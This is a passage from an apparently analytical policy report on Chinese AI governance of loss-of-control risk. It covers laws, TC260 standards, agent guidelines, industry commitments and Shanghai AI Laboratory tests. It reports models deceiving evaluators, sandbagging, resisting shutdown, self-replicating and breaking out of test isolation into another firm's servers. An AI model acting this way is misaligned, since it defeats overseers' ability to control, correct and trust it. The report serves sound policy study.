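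Tsinghua published the article in English alongside a Chinese translation, and the two differ in ways that matter for policy. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require whistleblower protections and incident reporting. The Chinese sentence omits both but keeps the registration of frontier systems and the monitoring of supercomputers. They also wanted governments to be ready to "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems, which the translator rendered as 管理, "manage". Where the English describes AI's potential to "develop ideas autonomously", the Chinese has 自主意识, roughly "autonomous consciousness", which is closer to the framework's self-aware machine. The translator kept some of the strongest proposals, including the power to halt development when a system shows worrying abilities. Since anyone could compare the two columns, haste seems a likelier explanation than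 censorship. Still, a Chinese official who read only the Chinese would have missed the demand for incident reporting, which the framework also lacks.

Bengio and colleagues also asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. They wanted developers to bear the burden of proving, with a structured argument and evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. The statements by Xi, Chen and the Foreign Ministry contain no comparable demands.

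#### An AI "Chernobyl"

Weng Chunlu, then a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior Communist Party officials, compared an extreme AI accident to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025), published in the policy journal China Soft Science, Weng objected that scholars treat AI as an ordinary social risk. Weng wrote that ordinary risk management monitors a danger as it develops and then limits its consequences. He proposed adding an earlier stage to study what is peculiar to AI and a later one to study the harm passed on to future generations.

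Weng's most distinctive claim concerns probability. Regulators usually weigh how likely an accident is against how bad it would be. For AI that breaks out of human control, Weng would have them treat the worst case as certain to happen and design final defences on that assumption. The proposals that follow are severe:

- Important AI systems should have a physical cut-off separate from their software, like the relay that trips when an electrical circuit fails.
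- A monitoring system should scan a model's underlying decision logic continuously as well as its outputs.
- Models that can write code on their own should undergo a "cognitive audit" every month, and robots' owners should pay a deposit in proportion to the damage the machine could do.
- If one region detects an extreme risk, it could force a freeze on certain functions of all similar systems worldwide until somebody has assessed them.
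- Development teams should carry lifelong responsibility for extreme risks.

The physical cut-off is the soundest of these, although like any stop switch it would fail once the model had copied itself elsewhere. The audit rule would now apply to almost every leading model, since writing code is one of their main commercial uses. The worldwide freeze would require every government to let any other government switch off its systems, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to agree to that.

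Weng cites Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the idea of an intelligence explosion, and a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others on a cleaning robot that learns the wrong goal. He ends with an idea adapted from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* science-fiction trilogy: a small group of people would live entirely apart from AI so that it could never learn how they think. The article shows that a student at the Party School could publish an argument for planning around an AI catastrophe, with support from a national research fund, but it doesn't represent the school's views, let alone the party's.

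#### Superintelligence at Fudan

In July 2026, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai released *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), a report for the World AI Conference at which Xi spoke. They wrote that superintelligence was turning from a technical fantasy into a practical problem. By superintelligence they mean a system that has first-person experience and self-awareness and knows how to preserve itself.

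They argue that the usual method of identifying, measuring and grading risks will fail for such a system, because the method assumes that AI improves smoothly, that experts can sort it into levels and that it remains a tool. They note that the European Union divided AI into levels of risk and then had to delay its high-risk rules because the technical standards weren't ready. This is weak evidence for their argument, because the delay shows that grading is slow and difficult for ordinary AI, not whether it would work for a superintelligent one.

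Yang and colleagues propose moving from one-way "alignment" to a two-way contract between people and machines. Software would monitor their work together for "ethical friction". When a conflict arose, the system would suspend the action and pass the decision to people, who would settle it by discussion.

This approach depends on somebody noticing the conflict. A model that deceives its evaluators, as in item 2.1.1(d) of the framework, could report no conflict and carry on. Contracts between people work partly because courts can punish whoever breaks them, but Yang and colleagues don't explain what would make a superintelligent system keep its promise.

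Despite its title, the paper is not mainly about loss of control in TC260's sense. It treats 失控 ("loss of control") as something that goes wrong when people use ordinary AI as a tool. A table on innovation lists value alignment next to privacy, among problems that engineers can solve and that would not cause a social crisis. The paper's leading example is a man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and killed himself, after which his father sued the company. That case concerns a chatbot's influence over a vulnerable person rather than a system that nobody could stop.

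#### Doubters

Chinese writers who play down the danger tend to question the evidence or the timing. Zheng, the Yicai commentator, questioned what the test incidents prove, and CAICT questioned how soon the harm could come. Neither position dismisses the risk as fantasy, and both leave room for more concern if the evidence changes. Since July 2026, a Chinese scholar who called the risk a fantasy would be disagreeing with Xi in public, which may discourage some from doing so.

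### Why China talks about loss of control

Four explanations are in circulation for why Chinese officials and scholars raise the subject. They predict different things.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Sincere concern | The same warnings at home and abroad, with causes and remedies, and some willingness to bear costs |
| Diplomacy | Warnings at international events, together with appeals for fair rules and access to technology |
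| Borrowing from the Western debate | Chinese texts that follow Western ones in their ideas and examples |
| The party's wish for control | Officials who treat unruly machines, unwelcome speech and foreign software as one kind of threat |

The scientists are the most likely to be sincerely concerned. Yao, Xue and Zhang put their names to an article that asked for costly measures, and gained no obvious diplomatic advantage. The technical parts of version 3.0 also suggest sincere concern, because TC260 described faults there that only engineers would care about. The evidence is weaker for the leadership. All three of Xi's statements had foreign listeners, and Chen Yixin's article for Chinese readers was about hostile foreigners. Xi has also not offered to slow development for the sake of safety. That doesn't prove insincerity, since governments often worry about a danger but decline to make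 the sacrifices needed to address it.

Diplomacy explains the setting of Xi's remarks well. At the White House he asked that the two countries use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", a request that is hard to separate from China's complaints about US chip controls. Calling for human control requires no sacrifice from China and makes Xi look responsible beside a US president who rejects regulation. Chen's article ends with similar language about a "fair and open international AI rules system" and "inclusive and balanced development". Such language appeals to the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, many of which fear that rich countries will shut them out of the technology. China is also recruiting members for its own AI grouping, and The Straits Times reports that Singapore is considering an invitation.

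But diplomacy doesn't explain why the message includes loss of control. Developing countries would welcome a promise of cheap models and fair access without it, and a diplomat wouldn't need TC260 to describe how a model disables its shutdown script.

Chinese writing on the risk clearly draws on Western work. Weng starts from Bostrom and Amodei, Yang and colleagues start from reports by Bengio and the World Economic Forum, and TC260's most vivid cases happened at US companies. But Yao and his Tsinghua colleagues helped write one of the central texts, so it would be unfair to call the Chinese work imitation. Where an idea came from is also weak evidence of how seriously people take it, since Chinese engineers are serious about machine learning despite having learned much of it from American papers.

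The ideas Chinese institutions left out are more informative than the ones they borrowed. They readily adopted scenarios such as a model that copies itself, an intelligence explosion, and a model that deceives its evaluators. But the framework omits duties that would expose developers to outside scrutiny, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and licences, and some of these are missing even from Tsinghua's translation. If fear of AI were the main motive, one would expect the institutions to have borrowed the duties along with the scenarios.

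The remaining explanation is the party's wish that nothing should escape its authority. Sheehan and Singer wrote in 2025 that AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's. Chen's article fits this explanation closely, because it connects political rumours, foreign chatbots and cyberattacks to the security of the political system. Weng's survey of research on technology getting out of control fits it even better. Weng describes a single problem that includes Bostrom's intelligence explosion, Amodei's badly trained robot and a Chinese law scholar's warning that ChatGPT could bring "ideological infiltration".

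Xi's appeals to Trump fit this explanation less obviously, because the party has no authority over American AI even when Americans control it. But the appeals make sense if Xi thinks an uncontrolled American model would be worse for China than a controlled one. The Hugging Face intrusion gives him reason to think so, since OpenAI's models could just as easily have got into a Chinese company's systems.

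Officials who care about authority still have good reasons to require shutdown switches, monitoring and tests for deception, and they would object to a misaligned model as much as a safety researcher would. They would be much less keen on independent auditors, protected whistleblowers or published incident reports, because each lets people outside the party check on it.

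## Laws and standards: what developers are obliged to do

Before a Chinese company opens an AI service to the public, it has to screen its training data for forbidden content, test the model's answers on politics and discrimination, label what the model generates and file an assessment with the CAC. Almost none of this work concerns loss of control. None of China's main AI laws, regulations and standards expressly obliges a developer to test whether a model deceives its evaluators or resists shutdown, or to tell anyone if it does. A few general duties would apply in some cases, usually after something had already gone wrong outside the laboratory.

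### The laws

The highest-ranking provision on AI is Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature added in a revision that took effect on 1 January 2026. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026), a translation of a newspaper article by Zou Xuegeng, who teaches law at the China University of Political Science and Law, includes the provision's first paragraph. Under that paragraph, the state supports AI research, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. The paragraph describes only what the state does, so a company cannot breach it, though a ministry could cite the article when drafting a duty to test models.

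Other parts of the law do bind companies. Network operators must protect their systems, and the revision raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures to 10 million yuan (about US$1.4 million). It set the same maximum for operators that fail to stop forbidden content, if the consequences are especially serious. The law also bans any person or organisation from breaking into someone else's network. The drafters presumably had human intruders in mind, and it is unclear whether a company violates the ban when its AI agent enters another firm's servers without being told to, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

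Judges may have to settle such questions case by case. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on how courts should decide disputes about AI. The rules that Zou highlights, in Cowhig's translation, concern face-swapping and voice cloning, which are forms of misuse. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and they give a developer a reason to be careful only when a model harms somebody who can identify the developer and sue.

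A general AI law could fill the gap, but China does not have one yet. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft AI law for the legislature, but the 2025 plan did not. According to PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the 2026 plan calls for faster progress on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, covering data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, cybersecurity, supply chains and key uses of AI. A rule on dangerous model behaviour could fit under algorithms or cybersecurity. But the list looks more like a programme of separate laws than one statute, which would continue the "small-incision" approach.

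### The 2023 measures and the duty to file

The main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's safety and file with the CAC. Although this is called a filing (备案), in practice it works much like a licence to offer the service to the public.

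The filing requirement depends on influence over the public. Because the measures exempt research and internal use, a developer has to file for a weak chatbot with a million users but not for a far more capable model that only its own staff use. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing, so a Chinese company running the same test would not have had to file with the CAC.

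The measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. The provider must also act against users who break the law with its service, and report them. Neither duty requires the provider to report a model that misbehaves without producing illegal content or helping a user break the law. Regulators can, however, inspect a service and ask the provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and an inspector could use that power to ask about deception by the model.

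Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. This is one of the few parts of AI policy with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The labels help people recognise fake videos, but a model that escaped its developer's control would be unlikely to keep attaching them.

One older rule applies to research before release. Under trial measures on science and technology ethics, in force since December 2023, organisations whose AI research raises sensitive ethical questions must set up a review committee. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings that pose risks to safety or health. The category of autonomous systems would probably include an agent that schedules power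 stations, but probably not a general-purpose model in training, which has no specific setting yet.

### Incidents and emergencies

Authorities could also learn of a loss of control through a cybersecurity incident report. Since November 2025, the CAC's national rules on incident reporting have required network operators to report serious incidents within an hour for critical infrastructure and within four hours for most other operators. If a developer's model broke out of a test and crippled the company's own network, the company would have to report it, whatever the cause. If the model hacked another firm and caused a serious incident there, that firm would have to report it too.

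This reporting duty applies only when an incident causes damage. A model that sabotages a shutdown script in a laboratory or hides its abilities from testers harms no network, so companies need not report the most useful early warnings. Even when a company does report a model's break-in, it might describe it to the CAC as an ordinary intrusion, since the company need not investigate why the model did it.

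The State Council's national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI safety among the risks to prepare for, along with others such as epidemics and cyberattacks. This gives officials a reason to plan for an AI emergency, but it doesn't require anything of developers. The more detailed guidelines for AI emergencies that TC260 issued that September don't mention loss of control.

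### Releasing a public chatbot

The 2023 measures do not specify what the safety assessment must cover. TC260 did so in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document (TC260-003) that set out what companies should check before filing. The committee then turned it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and China's standards administration issued in April 2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect that November. The "T" marks it as recommended, but according to its introduction it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignored it would have to convince the regulator some other way.

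Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to offer a text chatbot in Chinese and English. Its staff first sample each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They filter everything that remains. They also need consent to use personal information, a person in charge of intellectual property, and a second worker to review each safety label an annotator writes.

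The standard lists 31 risks for the company to look for:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
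| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of demanding services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical answers | 20 |

All 31 risks are listed under training data and generated content. Three of the commercial risks, such as unfair competition, are about how a company behaves, so a strict count would leave 28 about content. None of the 31 concerns human control over the model. Weapons and hacking have no entries either, although instructions for making a weapon might count as content that other laws prohibit.

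The company must then assemble at least 2,000 test questions that might draw out risky answers, and refresh them every month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850, or three-quarters, concern political content and discrimination. The company can divide the remaining 870 of the 2,000 as it likes. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, which need only cover the political and discriminatory risks.

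Two further sets of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The chatbot should refuse the questions in the first set and answer those in the second, which cover sensitive subjects including China's political system, history, heroes and martyrs, ethnicity and gender. The second set prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every sensitive question.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
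|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data | 98% clean |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% clean |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The pass marks for answers apply to the model's output before any filtering. A chatbot that gives 100 bad answers to 1,000 loaded questions passes, and the company can use filters in the finished service to catch more bad answers.

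The 90 percent mark is also an average across all the risks. If the company writes 50 questions on separatism out of 2,000, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The chatbot could fail all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points. That is tolerable for content, because the CAC can order a correction after release. An average would be a poor test of control, because a model that resisted shutdown in one run out of ten would be alarming.

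The company must also publish the chatbot's limitations, employ people to monitor it, open a complaints channel, and let users opt out, in no more than four clicks, of having their conversations used for training. It must assess the model again after every important update.

TC260's 2024 document let companies do the assessment themselves or hire someone else. They marked each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", gave evidence, and then wrote a report. For an in-house assessment, the legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legality all signed. This is a strength, because senior people had to vouch for the results by name. The standard's English translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubted how far anyone could enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies were competing so fiercely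 and releasing models so fast.

Some provisions would help with control although they were written for other purposes. The company must regularly inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. Searching for a trigger that an attacker planted is somewhat like searching for behaviour that appears only when nobody is testing. The company must also monitor inputs for attacks, keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users, and prepare emergency measures. It could do all of this and still not know whether the chatbot, once connected to tools, would ignore an order to stop.

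#### A warning that did not survive

TC260's 2024 document warned about deception, self-replication and self-modification, and in the same sentence advised providers to focus on malware and on biological and chemical weapons. The final national standard includes neither the warning nor the advice. The warning was already absent from the first draft.

The drafters almost certainly knew about the danger, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which later tested 21 models for self-replication, had helped to write the 2024 document. They may have cut the sentence because a national standard should contain verifiable requirements, and nobody could verify "caution". TC260 could have replaced it with a test, but in September 2024 it put the long-term risks in the framework instead, where companies are free to ignore them. TC260 did the same with weapons and malware, so the cut was not aimed at loss of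 control in particular.

### The agent guidelines of May 2026

A standard built around questions and answers suits chatbots better than agents. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued guidelines on agents. The guidelines aim both to regulate agents and to promote their development (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). In Chinese they are titled "implementation opinions" (实施意见), a type of document that courts do not enforce as law.

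The guidelines list loss of control as one of several risks. In Geopolitechs' translation, the agencies call for research to guard against data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering, system vulnerabilities and "loss of operational control". The Straits Times gives the last item as "operational loss of control". The first wording suggests that people can no longer operate the agent, and the second that the agent malfunctions while running.

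The CAC's own explanation is similarly ambiguous. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributed privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and 行为失控 to agents' high autonomy and high permissions. The last term is translated there as "behavioral loss-of-control", but as "behavioral malfunction" in Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026). The official was describing products already in large-scale use, so the CAC was treating some form of 失控 as a present problem four months before version 3.0 of the framework.

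The guidelines call for software tools that would improve the ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from non-compliant behaviour. The passage is in a chapter on the foundations for development, under a heading about software tools, and names no company, deadline or minimum performance. The Straits Times therefore overstates the obligation when it reports that the guidelines require developers to improve these abilities. It also refers to "improper" behaviour, but the Chinese text that Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, prints beside its translation has 非合规行为, "non-compliant behaviour". The two differ because an agent can comply with every written rule and still mislead the person using it.

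The provision on decisions is more promising. The agencies want clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make alone. The user keeps the right to know what the agent decides and the final say over it. A shop owner, for example, might let a purchasing agent reorder stock, require approval for a new supplier, and never let it take out a loan. Developers could build these limits into the software. The right to know matters most for misalignment, because an agent that hid a purchase would violate that right even if the purchase was a good one.

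Developers may face stricter duties in some sectors. The CAC and other regulators are to decide where agents may operate in sensitive fields and key industries, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls there under existing law. For entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer self-assessment, reporting and self-regulation by platforms and industry. Geopolitechs expects companies that sell to finance, health care, government or energy to need much more evidence of safety than makers of office software. As in the framework's grading scheme, strictness depends on where an agent is used, so a highly capable office agent would get the lighter treatment.

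The agencies also want voluntary credit ratings for companies in the agent business, and lawful discipline for those that hide information about defects. If "defects" came to include deception in testing, developers would have a commercial reason to disclose it, but only if someone else could find out.

Chinese experts' views of the danger help explain why the guidelines rely so much on permissions. According to Geopolitechs, many of these experts think American scenarios of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can impose computing quotas, credit ceilings and access limits, and can shut agents down. This argument is sensible for most commercial agents, but the July incident shows its weakness, because OpenAI's models got past the isolation that was supposed to limit them.

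The government also wants agents to spread quickly. The guidelines carry out the "AI+" policy of the State Council (2025), which according to the Cyberspace Administration of China aims for more than 70 percent adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027. The state has shown that it can act firmly on agents. Just over two weeks before the guidelines appeared, according to PolicyCN, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a Chinese agent company, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. That order on ownership was binding, whereas the guidelines on how agents behave are an opinion.

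### Agents in phones

MIIT went further in November 2026 with a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with a preinstalled agent. The ministry can enforce the notice because these devices need its licence to connect to telecom networks. According to 每经网's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), manufacturers must check during licence testing that the agent and the device work properly together, following the relevant standards. They must also assess the risk of fraud and the device's defences against it. If a device changes significantly after licensing, the manufacturer must report the change and have the device retested.

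Updates to devices already in use can change how an agent behaves, so they need care too. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that manufacturers must draw up a plan, submit it to experts and seek comments before offering an update to users. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also wants tighter management of how agents use permissions, communicate and carry out tasks. A ministry official told Xinhua that the notice should encourage innovation and consumer spending as well as protect users.

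This is the closest China's rules come to a compulsory safety test for agents. It could catch an assistant that reads messages without permission, which overlaps with the framework's entry on models that take permissions they weren't given. But the specific tests the two reports mention are for compatibility and fraud. An agent that behaved well during licence testing and badly afterwards would pass.

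Agents on these devices should also carry a unique identity code, modelled on national standards for connecting agents to one another. If an agent began attacking other systems, the code could help investigators find its maker, unless the agent or a hacker had removed it.

### From the framework to standards

In January 2025, TC260 circulated a draft plan of standards meant to turn the framework's advice into documents that companies could follow. The standards so far are mostly about data and content. They include the labelling standard, the chatbot standard (GB/T 45654), and companion standards on training data safety and annotation. They are weak evidence that the framework produces standards, because the chatbot standard grew out of a document six months older than the framework.

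The standard on grading risks has a clearer link to the framework. TC260 began work on it soon after version 2.0, but version 3.0, a year later, still set out the grading factors itself. If regulators finish the standard and refer to it in binding rules, companies will have to work out their own risk level, though a model still in the laboratory might have no grade.

For agents, the guidelines call for standards on key technologies, products, data exchange, uses, quality, security and certification. They support mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security. The software industry has been quicker, and the China Software Industry Association's (中国软件行业协会) *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) took effect in October 2025, the day it was issued. Its Chinese title includes "behaviour" (行为), so it at least addresses what agents do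 as well as what they write. As an association standard, it is voluntary, as is the framework's own appendix on agents.

Version 1.0 proposed registering AI systems above a capability threshold, which would have mattered most for advanced models, but no binding rule adopted the proposal. The 2023 measures apply based on influence on the public, the agent guidelines based on sector, and the November notice based on type of device. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 include capability as one of three grading factors, but set no numerical threshold and no duty to register. A company can therefore train the most capable model in China without triggering any legal requirement based on capability.

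### Does content control take the place of misalignment?

Content risk has received more regulatory effort than misalignment. Dangerous misuse does not seem to have crowded out misalignment, even though weapons and cyberattacks are the frontier risks that governments find easiest to understand. The chatbot standard has no entry for weapons or cyberattacks, and the 2024 warning about malware and weapons disappeared together with the one about deception.

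The conclusion applies to AI developers' duties before release, but not to Chinese law as a whole. The state has extensive rules on network security, and its controls on weapons materials predate chatbots. A regulator may have seen less need to repeat these in an AI standard. No older body of law covers misalignment, so omitting it from an AI standard leaves a larger gap.

It is harder to show that the effort spent on content would otherwise have gone to misalignment. The two probably compete for staff time inside a company, since people who must update keywords every week and test questions every month, with a filing at stake, have less time for tests that nobody requires. The same committee wrote both the content standard and the framework.

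The case is weaker at the level of government. The CAC has a legal mandate and long experience in policing content, and without that work it might have regulated AI less. The November notice came from a different ministry, which already ran its own device tests, so the CAC isn't dividing up a fixed amount of regulatory effort. The 2026 rules also cover permissions and behaviour more than those of 2023 to 2025 did. I think content control explains what Chinese regulators built first better than it explains why they haven't yet built anything for misalignment. The lack of an agreed test and the wish to spread agents quickly are at least as likely to be the reasons for that.

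### Can the filing system be extended?

A defender of the filing system could argue that the work on content built most of what a test for misalignment would need. Chinese developers already have assessment teams, question banks, pass marks and managers who sign the results, and they are used to holding a model back until it has been checked. The CAC is used to reading the reports. TC260 took only fourteen months to turn its 2024 document into a national standard, so it could add a group of loss-of-control risks to the list of 31 risks fairly quickly.

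The reply is convincing for weapons. Testers could write questions about nerve agents, add them to the set the chatbot should refuse, and apply the existing 95 percent mark or a stricter one. The company would need expert help with the questions, but not a new method.

It is only partly convincing for misalignment. The institutions (the gate, the signatures and the repeat assessment after updates) would transfer. The set of questions that a model should answer also offers a useful idea, because a good shutdown test should check both that the model stops when an authorised operator orders it to and that it carries on when an attacker impersonates one.

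The question-and-answer method would not transfer. Testers would have to give the model tools, a task and a reason to resist, then watch what it does. They would also need many more runs. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent runs, testers can be about 95 percent confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than three runs per thousand. At a rate just below that, an agent that acts thousands of times a day could still misbehave several times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

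A shutdown test under this standard would also lack independence, because the company writes the questions, draws the sample and may grade the answers itself. This is acceptable for content tests because the CAC can check the results by typing its own questions into the chatbot. To check a shutdown test, the CAC would need access to the model, its tools and the company's servers, ideally before release.

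## Company practice, safety tests and incidents

Chinese law does not require developers to test whether their models deceive evaluators or copy themselves, but researchers in Shanghai and Beijing run such tests. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most detailed results. The companies that make the best-known Chinese models have published much less, and foreign testers produced the two findings about recent Chinese models that are most relevant to loss of control.

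### The industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments. According to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), an industry consortium guided by the industry ministry, MIIT, led the effort, and the ministry's research institute, CAICT, announced it. The signatories listed in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek, which the English translation calls "DeepQuest". Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is not among these first signatories.

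The six commitments cover safety teams, model testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research. Only the research commitment mentions control over AI systems. In it, companies promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, along with bias and discrimination, and to share their findings. A company that published one paper on the subject could fairly say it had kept this promise. The testing commitment is more demanding because it calls for red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find its faults, before every release or update. But its priorities are reasoning, decision-making and reliable performance in fields such as health care and finance.

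Nothing in the Chinese commitments would stop a company from releasing a model. Zhipu had already made a firmer promise at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the 16 companies that signed there agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. Singer suggests that the Chinese commitments avoid such red lines because the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This is a reasonable guess, but no reason appears in the commitments.

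They also set no date for reporting back and appoint nobody to check. The alliance's safety benchmark, launched in April 2024, gives some idea of what its members test. CAICT describes more than 500,000 test inputs on forbidden content, leaked information and social ethics, and over 80 templates for prompt attacks. A model could pass all of these tests while hiding its abilities from evaluators.

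CAICT's advice to companies in the same month came closer to a stopping rule. It said a company should delay or cancel deployment if it faces a high-priority risk that it cannot soon reduce. For medium- and low-priority risks, it recommended milder responses and monitoring. Companies rank the risks themselves, but CAICT later classed loss of control as "medium-low". Under that rating, the advice to delay or cancel deployment would not cover loss of control.

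The commitments could still lead to binding rules. Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations and self-discipline pledge of 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But those rules were part of the CAC's long-standing work on online content, and two years after the signing, no binding rule included the promise about uncontrollable agents.

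### The safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has no formal power over companies. Its founders presented it in February 2025, around the AI Action Summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. At first it mostly held conferences and talks with foreign counterparts, while its members published technical work under their own names.

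In its review of 2024, AI Safety in China counted more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations in Concordia AI's database and at least three government-backed institutes that had published tests for frontier risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of frontier risk tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Institutes without legal powers can test any model that the public can use or download, but they need the company's consent to test one still in training.

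### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is separate from TC260's framework. The Shanghai framework defines red lines, which are outcomes nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings. A model in the green zone can go into ordinary use with monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

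Evaluators using the Shanghai framework classify a model by where people will use it, what could trigger harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document from Concordia AI and Z.ai, explains that the triggers can include misalignment in the model itself. TC260's three grading factors (scenario, intelligence and scale) include no equivalent to the trigger factor. An evaluator using the Shanghai framework could therefore treat two equally capable models differently because one of them misleads its testers.

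Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework came out in July 2026. It sets red lines for loss of control, cyberattacks, biological threats and large-scale manipulation, but companies are not required to observe them.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the first version of the framework to 18 models, none of which crossed a red line. Six were Alibaba's, two were DeepSeek's, and none came from Zhipu or Moonshot.

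| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |

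These verdicts depend heavily on where the laboratory set its thresholds. It put most models in the green zone for self-replication, but a paper it released later that year reported a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication in more than half of the models it tested. Both results could be right if a model can show some tendency to copy itself without reaching the yellow line. A regulator would need to know exactly what result moves a model from one zone to the next.

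### Tests for deception

To test honesty under pressure, the laboratory's researchers asked each model a neutral question to establish what it "believed", then pressured it to answer otherwise and compared the two answers. About 83 percent of the models changed their answers under pressure. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more honest.

Another test was for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The researchers measured each model's score on a broad knowledge exam and then told it to aim for a particular accuracy. Models with strong reasoning that followed instructions closely were more prone to sandbagging. This shows that a model can hide its ability on request, which would help a dishonest developer. It is weaker evidence that a model would do so without being asked, as the models did in Apollo Research's 2024 arithmetic test.

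The laboratory updated its report in February 2026 and examined how deception arises. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned, or further trained, four open-weight models. Training on wrong answers about medicine, mathematics or code made the models more dishonest on unrelated subjects, and subtle errors often had as much effect as severe ones.

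Liu and colleagues then mixed wrong medical answers into clean training data in different proportions. When only 1 percent of the data was bad, dishonesty under pressure rose by roughly 30 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 24 points in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. Cleaner data reduced the effect but did not remove it. They call data cleaning "effective" in their list of changes but necessary and insufficient in their main text, and the second description fits the results better.

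This deception experiment is the most useful for policy because nobody told the models to deceive. It also suggests that a bank or hospital could accidentally damage a model when adapting it to its own work. The developer's tests before release would not detect the damage.

### Tests for uncontrolled AI research

The laboratory uses "uncontrolled AI R&D" to mean a model that appears to share its developers' aims during AI research while pursuing others. In version 3.0, TC260 was worried about a different risk, that AI could speed up its own development beyond human control. A good result in the Shanghai tests therefore offers little reassurance about this second risk.

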